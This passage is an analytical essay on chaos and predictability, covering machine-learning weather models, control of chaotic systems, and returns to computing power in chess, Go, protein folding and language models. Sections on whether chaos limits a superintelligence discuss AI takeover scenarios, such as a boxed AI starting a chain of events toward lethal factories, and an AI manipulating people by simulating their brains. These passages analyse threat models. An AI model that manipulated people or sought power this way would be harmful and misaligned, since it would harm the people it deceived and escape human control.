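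Machine learning has increased the speed of forecasting much more than its range. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of trained models at 10,000 to 100,000 times that of physics-based ones. Percentages like those for GraphCast count how often one system beats another, not by how much. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei, remains skilful for 9.3 days when it forecasts in one-day steps. Machine-learning models also usually take their starting states from a physics-based system that combines observations with an earlier forecast. So although they have reduced the model error, they still depend on the same measurements.

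AI weather models are also less reliable for events more extreme than any in their training data. UC Santa Cruz's *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every hurricane above Category 2 from a model's training data. They then gave the model conditions that lead to a Category 5 hurricane within days. It forecast a storm every time, but never one stronger than Category 2. When the researchers removed only the strong Atlantic hurricanes and left in the Pacific ones, the model could forecast strong Atlantic hurricanes. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models do.

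### Why the butterfly is missing

Selz and Craig (2023) tested whether Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model, reproduces the butterfly effect. They ran pairs of forecasts from slightly different starting states, then made the difference a thousand times smaller and ran them again. The smaller difference grew very fast at first in physics-based models, as Lorenz's 1969 argument predicts, but slowly in Pangu-Weather.

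For their 2026 paper, Selz and Craig tested several more models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically realistic way. Some showed no fast early growth and no sign of a forecast limit. Others showed fast growth, but only because of numerical noise in their calculations.

Chen and colleagues examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts, including GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger patterns over time, as they should. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, but their evidence for this is thin. The study covered only one starting date, and three of the models began with small-scale errors that were already about as large as they could get, which left little growth to reproduce. Only NeuralGCM-ENS, a hybrid of physics and machine learning, started with much smaller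 errors, and these did not grow as expected.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the models forecast accurately and fail to reproduce the butterfly effect for the same reason. The training data leave out small eddies and rapid changes, so a model can learn the average effect of small eddies on large weather patterns without learning how errors in those eddies multiply.

The test used a set of equations in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns and 256 fast ones for small eddies. Twelve neural networks of identical design were trained on records of this artificial weather, some more complete than others. The networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. The networks trained on every variable at every time step had errors about seven times as large, and tiny differences between their starting states grew rapidly.

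Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its 24-hour version stays skilful for 9.3 days, but its one-hour version lasts only 2.0 days, with errors that grow in a way resembling the butterfly effect. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps and adds some error of its own at each one, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with artificial weather, where the researchers controlled exactly what data each network received.

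They also trained a model to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's, and it stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past. A physics-based simulation run backwards breaks down almost at once, because friction and mixing destroy information, much as stirring milk into coffee does. The contrast shows that the learned model's weather is much smoother than real weather, so we cannot infer from slow error growth in such a model that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

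### A month of skill, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer than two weeks. They started GraphCast from the best available estimate of the weather on a past date and compared its forecast with what happened. They then calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the normal uncertainty in such estimates.

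Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The ten-day forecast error fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted the forecast to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and still had detectable skill at 33 days. They took this as a sign that errors in small eddies may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

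Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather of the following weeks. Hindsight is also very powerful in a chaotic system, as Lorenz's doubling rule shows. For any record of twenty coin tosses, there is a starting number, specified to about one part in a million, from which the rule produces a number above one half for every head and below one half for every tail, but that doesn't make coin tosses predictable.

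The weather is a harder test than the coin. The starting state contains only about 1.6% as many adjustable numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce, so Vonich and Hakim could not have fitted just any sequence. Forecasts that they fitted to only the first 14 days also stayed better than ordinary ones until about day 30. But the fitting had kept those forecasts close to the real weather until day 14. From then on, they were much like an ordinary forecast that starts on day 14, which would also stay useful for many days.

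When Vonich and Hakim put the improved starting states into Pangu-Weather, its four-day forecast error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. If the changes had only corrected mistakes in the starting data, they should have helped both models by similar amounts. Some of the difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the information in the new starting states.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) instead left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 ten-day periods. This reduced the error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the error came from the starting data or the model.

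Vonich and Hakim also repeated the fit under a stricter rule, accepting a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states then reduced GraphCast's error by only 31% on their own, instead of 79%, but Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14% to 21%. Part of the original gain was probably a real correction to the starting data, and much of the rest compensated for GraphCast's flaws. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result points to a later limit on forecasting. The result does not establish a later limit, and it could hardly test Lorenz's argument, because GraphCast lacks the fast growth of small errors.

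### What stays predictable

Past the forecast limit, we can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in March, but we know how often it rains there in March. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. In some chaotic systems, though, the statistics also change unpredictably.

Forecasters also use probabilities for days within the limit. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and if it rains in 35 of them, they put the chance of rain at about 70%. Palmer notes that the runs stay close together on some days and quickly separate on others, so forecasters can tell when to trust a forecast. Aid agencies now send food and medicine before a disaster if its probability exceeds a level they set in advance.

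More computing is very useful for estimating the risk of rare weather. If a destructive storm has a 1% chance of occurring, there is about a 60% chance that none of 50 runs of a weather model will contain it. With 1,000 runs, it would almost certainly appear in at least one. The larger set gives a better estimate of the risk, provided the model can produce such a storm, but it doesn't show whether the storm will come.

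Some parts of the climate system change slowly enough to be predictable for months. During an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm, and because water stores so much heat, the warmth can last for most of a year. Forecasters can often predict an El Niño six months ahead. An El Niño changes the odds of a wet or dry season in many parts of the world. Forecasters might therefore raise their estimate of the chance of an unusually wet winter from a third to a half, but they still cannot predict which days will be wet.

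Over decades, the long-run averages change as greenhouse gases trap more heat. Scientists can estimate that warming without predicting the weather on any particular day, just as we can estimate when a pan of water will boil without knowing where the first bubble will form.

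## Whether unpredictability limits power

Heninger and Johnson argue in a 2023 essay for AI Impacts that if no mind can forecast the weather months ahead, even a superintelligence might have less power over the world than many people expect. They start from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intellect vast enough to know every force in nature and the position of every object would see the future as clearly as the past. In a world like that, an agent could always do better by thinking harder.

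Heninger and Johnson answer that chaos makes this impossible, because nobody can measure the present perfectly. To plan, an agent has to predict what each of its possible actions would lead to. So when success depends on predicting a chaotic system, every agent soon reaches a limit, and extra intelligence is worth much less. They assume a mind with unlimited memory and computing power, so any limit they find also applies to lesser minds.

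Their companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), applies this to a story people tell about AI. A superintelligence locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could foresee, ending with tiny factories powerful enough to kill everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because it would pass through something chaotic. Heninger and Johnson admit that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story, and they offer the page as a starting point for discussion, "not a list of conclusions".

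In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), the computer scientist Guinn estimated how much further ahead a superintelligence could predict. He used a rule that squares a number and subtracts 1.9, then does the same to the result every second. If the number is a position in metres and the starting value is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it to 74 seconds, and measuring as precisely as he thinks physics could ever allow extends it to about two and a half minutes. In his example of three bodies moving under gravity, more precise measurement extends the forecast from about half an hour to nearly three hours.

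He also looked for diminishing returns where there is no chaos. The chess program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games, and it was no more likely to find the best move after examining a billion positions than after eight million. But the "best" move was the one Stockfish chose after an even longer search, so the test could not detect good moves that Stockfish misses. Stockfish must have missed some, because DeepMind's AlphaZero beat it easily, as Guinn mentions.

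Guinn concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly more capable than people. This doesn't follow from his calculations, because most human goals don't depend on predicting the exact path of a chaotic system. He also concedes that a small advantage can be enough. A trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its competitors can dominate a market. He estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60–70% of games.

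### Chaos in human behaviour

People are a more important case than the weather, because an AI that wanted power would have to deal with them. In AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), Heninger and Johnson look for chaos at every scale from molecules to societies. The clearest evidence comes from small groups of neurons. In one guinea pig network, uncertainty about the network's state doubles every 5 to 10 milliseconds. Other researchers showed flashing lights to people and salamanders. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine, the response repeats only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, the response is chaotic, and people say the light flickers.

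The evidence for chaos in whole brains is weaker. During an epileptic seizure the brain's electrical activity is clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or just noisy. Heninger and Johnson call the overall answer "less clear than we had hoped". They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, but consider it only plausible that some human abilities depend on chaos amplifying uncertainty about single atoms.

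If Heninger and Johnson are right, a superintelligence could not manipulate someone by simulating their brain, trying a thousand sentences on the simulation and then saying the one that worked best. Where the brain is chaotic, the simulation would stop matching the person within about a second. The superintelligence would have to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave, as we do. Heninger and Johnson suggest that the limit on manipulation may therefore be fairly low. They proposed checking this against the most effective brainwashing that people have managed, but had not yet done so.

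This is a good argument against perfect control of one particular person, but manipulation rarely requires that. A con artist who knows that lonely people tend to answer friendly letters doesn't need to know any victim's next thought. If one person in a hundred replies, he can write to ten thousand. In conversation, he can adjust to the victim's reactions, so he never has to predict much beyond the next reply.

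Heninger and Johnson also think chaos could make human-level AI harder to build. If neurons amplify uncertainty from their proteins, a faithful simulation of a brain has to include the proteins and perhaps the atoms. They list published estimates of the computing power a simulation needs, which already range from 10^11 to 10^43 operations a second. This difficulty matters little for AI that doesn't copy a brain. Even a copied brain could be as intelligent as the original after their thoughts diverged, just as a weather model that is wrong about next month's storms still produces realistic storms. If the brain uses chaos only as a source of randomness, a computer can use random numbers instead.

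### Steering instead of forecasting

Heninger (2023) uses pinball to illustrate how chaos limits any player's skill, since nobody can predict more than about 12 bounces between the discs. Yet expert players can keep a ball in play for a very long time, using a strategy Heninger also describes. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They don't need to predict the chaotic bounces because they avoid the part of the table where those happen.

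The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that the example refutes the argument, because the main limit on the best players is their own fatigue. In his view, prediction and control are parts of the same problem, and an agent that can steer a system has less need to forecast it. Fast reactions, good forecasts and strong pushes can partly replace one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely unstable, but fairly simple control systems can hold it in place because they react quickly. Sometimes an agent doesn't need to act on the chaotic system at all. For example, a government can reduce hurricane damage without predicting hurricanes if it stops subsidising insurance for houses on the coast.

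Before chaos theory existed, people hoped to control unstable systems. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled a talk from around 1950 in which von Neumann divided the weather into stable processes, which computers would predict, and unstable ones, which people would control with small disturbances in the right places. Dyson thought the plan failed because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable.

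In 2021 the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen modelled how far short-range forecasts can replace long-range ones. In their model, a decision-maker keeps making costly adjustments to a changing environment. They found that short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even if adjustments are expensive, the distant future is very uncertain and the decision-maker cares a lot about it. A shop that reorders umbrellas every week, for example, has little use for a forecast of the weather in three months. Long-range forecasts matter more for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how high to build a dam. But even the dam's designer needs to know only how often large floods occur, not when the next one will come.

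AI Impacts accepts part of this reply. It says its argument may be weaker than it looks, partly because engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system or control which chaotic pattern occurs. City planners, for example, try to design roads so that traffic flows smoothly. AI Impacts adds that anyone who makes plans has a reason to make the world less chaotic, because plans then work better.

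### How to control a chaotic system

The same sensitivity that makes forecasts fail lets a controller produce large effects with small pushes. Lorenz's doubling rule for numbers between 0 and 1 leaves two-thirds unchanged, because doubling it and subtracting the result from 2 gives two-thirds again. But this balance is unstable, because any small distance from two-thirds doubles at each step.

Suppose someone can measure the number to within 0.001 and nudge it after every step. Each nudge leaves the number within 0.001 of two-thirds. By the next step it is at most 0.002 away, and a nudge of no more than 0.003 brings it back. With measurements this precise, someone can forecast the number for only about eight steps but can hold it near two-thirds for as long as they keep measuring and nudging it.

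Ott, Grebogi and Yorke developed a general method of this kind in *Controlling Chaos* (1990). The motion of a chaotic system never repeats, but Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues explain in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems* that it passes close to infinitely many unstable repeating motions. The controller picks one and waits until the system comes near it. Whenever the system starts to drift away, the controller slightly changes some setting, such as a voltage, to bring it back. Under Lorenz's rule, the number comes within 0.01 of two-thirds about once in 50 steps, so the wait would be short.

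The controller can work without the system's equations, because past measurements show how the system behaves near the chosen motion. Within months, experimenters had used the method on a metal ribbon that bent chaotically in a changing magnetic field. They could switch the ribbon between two repeating motions whenever they liked.

The sensitivity of three-body motion also helps engineers steer spacecraft. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used the small amount of fuel left in the ISEE-3 spacecraft to steer it past the Moon five times and on towards a comet, which it reached in 1985. They could measure its position and correct its course along the way.

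Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tried to control the system described by Lorenz's three equations from 1963. A graph of the solution looks like a butterfly, and the system circles one wing and switches to the other at irregular intervals. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep it on one wing. Their program estimated the system's state from imperfect measurements and ran several forecasts from slightly different starting points. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), the program gave the system a tiny push whenever any of three forecasts showed a switch, and this kept it on the same wing at least 80% of the time.

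*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) then used a larger model that represents weather around a circle of latitude. The program could observe only part of the model, and imperfectly, but small pushes still prevented extreme events.

### What a controller has to know

Steering an unstable system requires frequent measurements, a good short-range model and some way to push the system, rather than a long-range forecast. The error in Lorenz's number doubles at each step, so someone who checks it only every eighth step lets the error grow 256-fold between nudges and loses control. According to the data-rate theorem in control theory, a controller has to receive information at least as fast as the instability destroys it. If errors double every second, the controller needs at least one bit a second.

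A controller must also act in time. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, considered systems that change as fast as the controller can measure and respond. They calculated each push one or more cycles ahead, so a slow controller has to forecast better. Miyoshi and Sun's method also depends on forecasts. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) reports that the method worked only when the program artificially widened the spread of its forecasts. This is probably because the program needs some forecasts that switch wings and some that don't to choose a push.

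Dyson's objection is strongest against very small pushes made far in advance. If small differences in the weather double every two days, the effect of a push grows 32-fold in ten days, but so does the effect of every disturbance that nobody measured. A push much smaller than those disturbances might set off a tornado, but nobody could use it to do so on purpose, because its effect is lost among theirs.

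A controller with a less precise goal can use weaker pushes. *Partial control of chaos* describes a simulation of Lorenz's equations in which the controller only had to stop the system from settling into a steady state. Corrections of at most 0.055 were enough, even though the random disturbances could be as large as 0.080.

The limit of 0.055 in *Partial control of chaos* (2018) was roughly the smallest that worked, so even this modest aim needed a minimum amount of force.

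Controlling the real weather is much harder. Miyoshi and Sun's experiments used simulated weather, and the program already had the right equations for it. Nagai, Bai and colleagues (2025) write that even for Lorenz's three equations, it remains uncertain how well the approach compares with other control methods. The larger obstacle is that people have no good way to push the atmosphere. Miyoshi and Sun note that cloud seeding has had only limited success, mainly because it works only in air that already holds more water vapour than it can normally keep. They say people could control real weather if the necessary pushes are "within our engineering capability", a condition quoted in IFLScience's *Taming the Butterfly*.

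So the rejoinder is right that a controller needs information, but it mostly needs information about the present and the near future, and chaos doesn't prevent it from getting that. More intelligence would help the controller choose better pushes, but would not by itself provide the sensors or the machines that do the pushing.

AI Impacts argues that complete control of a person's brain is impossible because it would take more than one input a second, some of them at precise microscopic points inside the brain. But an employer can usually get work done on time without complete control, using only a weekly meeting and a salary.

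### Better than its rivals

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a superintelligence with people instead of with an all-knowing mind. People can plan in a world full of chaotic systems, so chaos does not make planning impossible. To show that a superintelligence would have little advantage over us, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth using. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that human science is nearly finished. The sceptic would also have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system.

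The first part of this reply is unfair to Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that chaos makes intelligence less useful, not that it makes planning impossible. The second part is stronger, and they largely agree with it. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that people using specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. Their evidence was that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma. It considers Barak and Edelman's conclusion unlikely, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos.

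A small advantage matters more when rivals compete often. Suppose chance plays such a large role that the more intelligent side wins only 55% of contests. Over 100 independent contests, it wins more than half about 82% of the time, and over 1,000 it almost always does. Unpredictability therefore protects people better against an AI that makes a single attempt to take power than against one that competes with them every day in business or research.

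### What chaos rules out

Some tasks are beyond any mind, however intelligent. No mind could predict the day of a storm six months ahead, or say one sentence today and rely on it to start a particular war in ten years without intervening again. If human brains are as chaotic as Heninger and Johnson suspect, no mind could predict exactly what a particular person will say next spring either. In all these cases, disturbances that the agent never measured grow while it waits.

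Chaos is much less of an obstacle when an agent can prepare for several outcomes, or check its progress and correct it. A shipping company can't know which of its ships will meet a storm next winter, but it can build stronger hulls and change a ship's route when a storm appears in the five-day forecast. Proving a theorem, writing a program, or designing a machine whose parts move on rails doesn't require predicting a chaotic system. A superintelligence could be far better than people at such work, and its plans could still succeed despite a chaotic step if it had the time and equipment to try again.

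## What extra computing power has bought in measured tasks

Many tasks involve no chaos, and for a few of them, decades of records show how results improved as computers grew more powerful. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected such records for five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In each field, people had to keep multiplying their computing power to get equal improvements. Thorstad relies on this study in his case against an intelligence explosion.

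### Five fields

Thompson and colleagues plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, and fitted a straight line for each. The slope of each line gives the gain from ten times as much computing. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in performance each line accounts for.

| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
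|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil (BP only) | Exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 85% |

Elo ratings turn the results of games into a scale on which only differences matter. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

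1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game. That is 0.5 for equal players, 0.80 for a lead of 242 points and 0.91 for a lead of 400. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, applies the formula to the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. Komodo should take about 94% of the points, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

Chess programs need a lot of computing power because they look ahead. If a player has ten possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38% a year on average, or tenfold about every seven years, and their ratings rose by about 38 points a year. Exponential growth in computing power therefore produced roughly linear growth in ratings.

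Elo is a logarithmic scale, so returns diminish much less than the gains in Elo points suggest. A player with a 242-point Elo lead, the gain from ten times the computing, scores about four points for each one the opponent scores. With a hundred times the computing the ratio is about 16 to 1, and with a thousand times it is about 65 to 1. Returns still diminish, because each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the ratio by only about four.

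The study may also overstate the effect of computing, because programmers improved their methods over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues mention an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary PC from 1994 would have matched Garry Kasparov, whom IBM needed a supercomputer to beat. They answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of computing directly, for example by letting a weather model run for longer than a real forecast would allow. This answer is convincing for chess, because the designers of IBM's Deep Blue expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the study's 242.

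The oil figure is much less reliable. Thompson and colleagues had planned to study four companies, but two had too little data and they did not trust Chevron's, which often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. That left only BP. They also estimate that drilling success rates fall by 14 percentage points a year as companies use up the easy sites. BP's computing power grew by 70% a year, which by their formula raises the success rate by only about 10 points a year. Taken literally, these estimates mean that BP's success rate would have fallen by about 4 points every year for two decades.

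### Protein folding after AlphaFold 2

The trend line for protein folding is fitted to five programs, because hardly any of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing power the researchers had used. Two of the five are AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2 used more computing power than AlphaFold but also had a new design, and a line through five points doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

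AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100 at the 2020 contest, so another gain of 6.7 points would nearly reach the maximum. Researchers moved on to other problems. In 2022 DeepMind published predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins, almost all those known to science. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, though it makes more mistakes on these combinations than on single proteins. Progress on the original score has nearly stopped because little of that task remains, so the slowdown is not evidence about the returns on the next task.

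### Scaling laws for language models

Language models allow a cleaner measurement, because a developer can train the same design at many sizes and compare the results. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's error in predicting text follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the error by about the same percentage. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with a floor, the irreducible error that remains because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next:

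loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the fragment that comes next.

The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments of training text, which gives a loss of 1.94. If a developer uses ten times as much compute and makes both the model and the text about 3.2 times as large, the loss falls to 1.86. The part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 29%, from 0.25 to about 0.17, and the next tenfold increase removes about 29% of what is left. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct fragment rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and it could never exceed 18.5%.

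A power law that approaches a floor can look like a logarithm over a few tenfold increases in computing power. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their five fields and found very small exponents, between 0.02 and 0.11. These exponents mean little for chess and Go because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change the exponent without changing the result of any game.

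Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources goes further than either curve. One argument for it comes from test scores. As developers add compute, the score on a given test rises along an S-shaped curve from near zero to near the maximum. This rise takes a roughly similar number of tenfold increases in compute for easy and hard tests. Psychologists use the same S-shape to describe how the chance of solving an IQ question rises with ability. If equal steps in ability need equal multiples of compute, then ability grows with the logarithm of compute.

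A score can't go above 100%, so it must flatten eventually, whatever the underlying law. Test designers also choose questions that current models find hard but not impossible, which helps to make the curves for different tests look alike. A logarithmic scale is a convenient way to count compute, but it doesn't show what new things a system can do after one more step on that scale, or how much they are worth.

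### How Go programs passed the human range

Go shows that logarithmic returns to computing need not slow a program's progress much. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of rating points, and computing grows tenfold every few years, the program's rating rises at a constant rate, even through the human range.

Go programs gained an average of 84 rating points a year, according to Thompson and colleagues. At that rate, a program would take about twenty years to climb from the level of a strong amateur, rated about 2,100, to that of the human champion Shin Jinseo, rated about 3,800. The last part of the climb was much faster. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, five months later. By late 2017, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,135.

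One reason is that computing can grow in jumps. A team that moves its program to a machine a thousand times as powerful gains about 740 points, if the average slope holds. Training also produces jumps, because a program that starts from nothing gets its early tenfold increases in computing within minutes. The total computing used for training grows more than 4,000-fold between the end of the first minute and the end of the third day.

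Go programs also improved because of better methods. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, though it played on 4 of Google's AI chips and the earlier version used 48. Better methods may be why computing power explains only about half of the variation in Go programs' performance.

The next 246 points still take ten times as much computing power as the last 246, which is a good reason to expect progress to become expensive. Thompson and colleagues warned that it would as chip prices fell more slowly. So far, companies have paid for the extra computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the quarterly additions grow tenfold in two and a half years.

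### When steady gains look like a threshold

In the earlier example of a 100-step job, small gains on single steps looked like a new ability once we scored finished jobs. More generally, if each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, and the number of steps that a system completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors at each step are independent, the longest job with a 50% chance of being finished without an error is just under 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, about 69 at 99%, and about 693 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the longest feasible job about ten times as long.

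A dispute over early language models involved a similar calculation. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described "emergent abilities", which larger models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

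Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jump came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right only 3% of the time. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly right answers, performance rose smoothly with size. Wei answered that someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, not one with most digits correct.

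Schaeffer's result undermines the idea that something suddenly changes inside the model, and it suggests that a developer with the right measure could predict an ability before it appears. But users care about fully correct answers, and those did appear rather suddenly.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how this works on longer tasks. The researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so performance depended only on careful execution.

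Nearly all the models got the first step right, but larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones. Even the best model in this test, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the benefit of size shrank as models grew, but they compared at most four sizes of any one model.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but models made more mistakes after Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Larger models were also affected. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected by earlier errors and could do far more in a single turn. At 80% reliability, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 added 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% per step.

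Adding numbers is an artificial test, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, and a pocket calculator would do better than every model they tested. The formula also ignores that people doing real work can often notice and undo mistakes. Longer tasks may still require much more compute, because a developer has to halve the error rate to double the number of steps a model can complete. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible part of Chinchilla's loss, ten times the compute would let a model complete tasks about 1.4 times as long.

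### Two measures of recent progress

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and METR records how long they take. It then tests a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. The model's 50% task horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. It therefore reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them.

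By this measure, GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. The horizon thus grew 270-fold, or doubled about eight times, in three years. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by 1.4, that growth would have required about sixteen tenfold increases. Most of it must therefore have had other causes, probably including training in reasoning and better use of tools.

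The other measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many tests into one scale. In outline, the method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, chosen to best explain all the scores. The best score has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. The table shows three models on both measures. The index scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from Epoch AI's article *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and the last column gives the number of doublings from one minute to the horizon.

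| Model | Released | Index | Task horizon | Doublings from one minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours | 7.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | About 40 hours | 11.2 |

The horizon in hours grows exponentially, while the index and the last column both climb steadily. Each doubling of the horizon went with about 4 points on the index between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 4.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index works like Elo, where equal steps multiply the odds of success by the same factor, so it is already a kind of logarithm. METR reports plain time, so the same progress looks exponential on its chart and linear on the index.

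So neither chart can show whether returns are diminishing, because that depends on how much more valuable a system is if it can do a 40-hour task instead of a 4-hour one.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes the figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra from a report in The Information. He adds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the models still do worse than people on work that calls for judgement.

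Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 on Epoch AI's index, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new overall record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after about fifteen months, a gain of about 19 points a year. Small differences between editions of the index deserve little weight because Epoch AI has changed its statistical method, as Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) explains. There is other evidence of faster progress, though. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that a METR investigation at Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between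 March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

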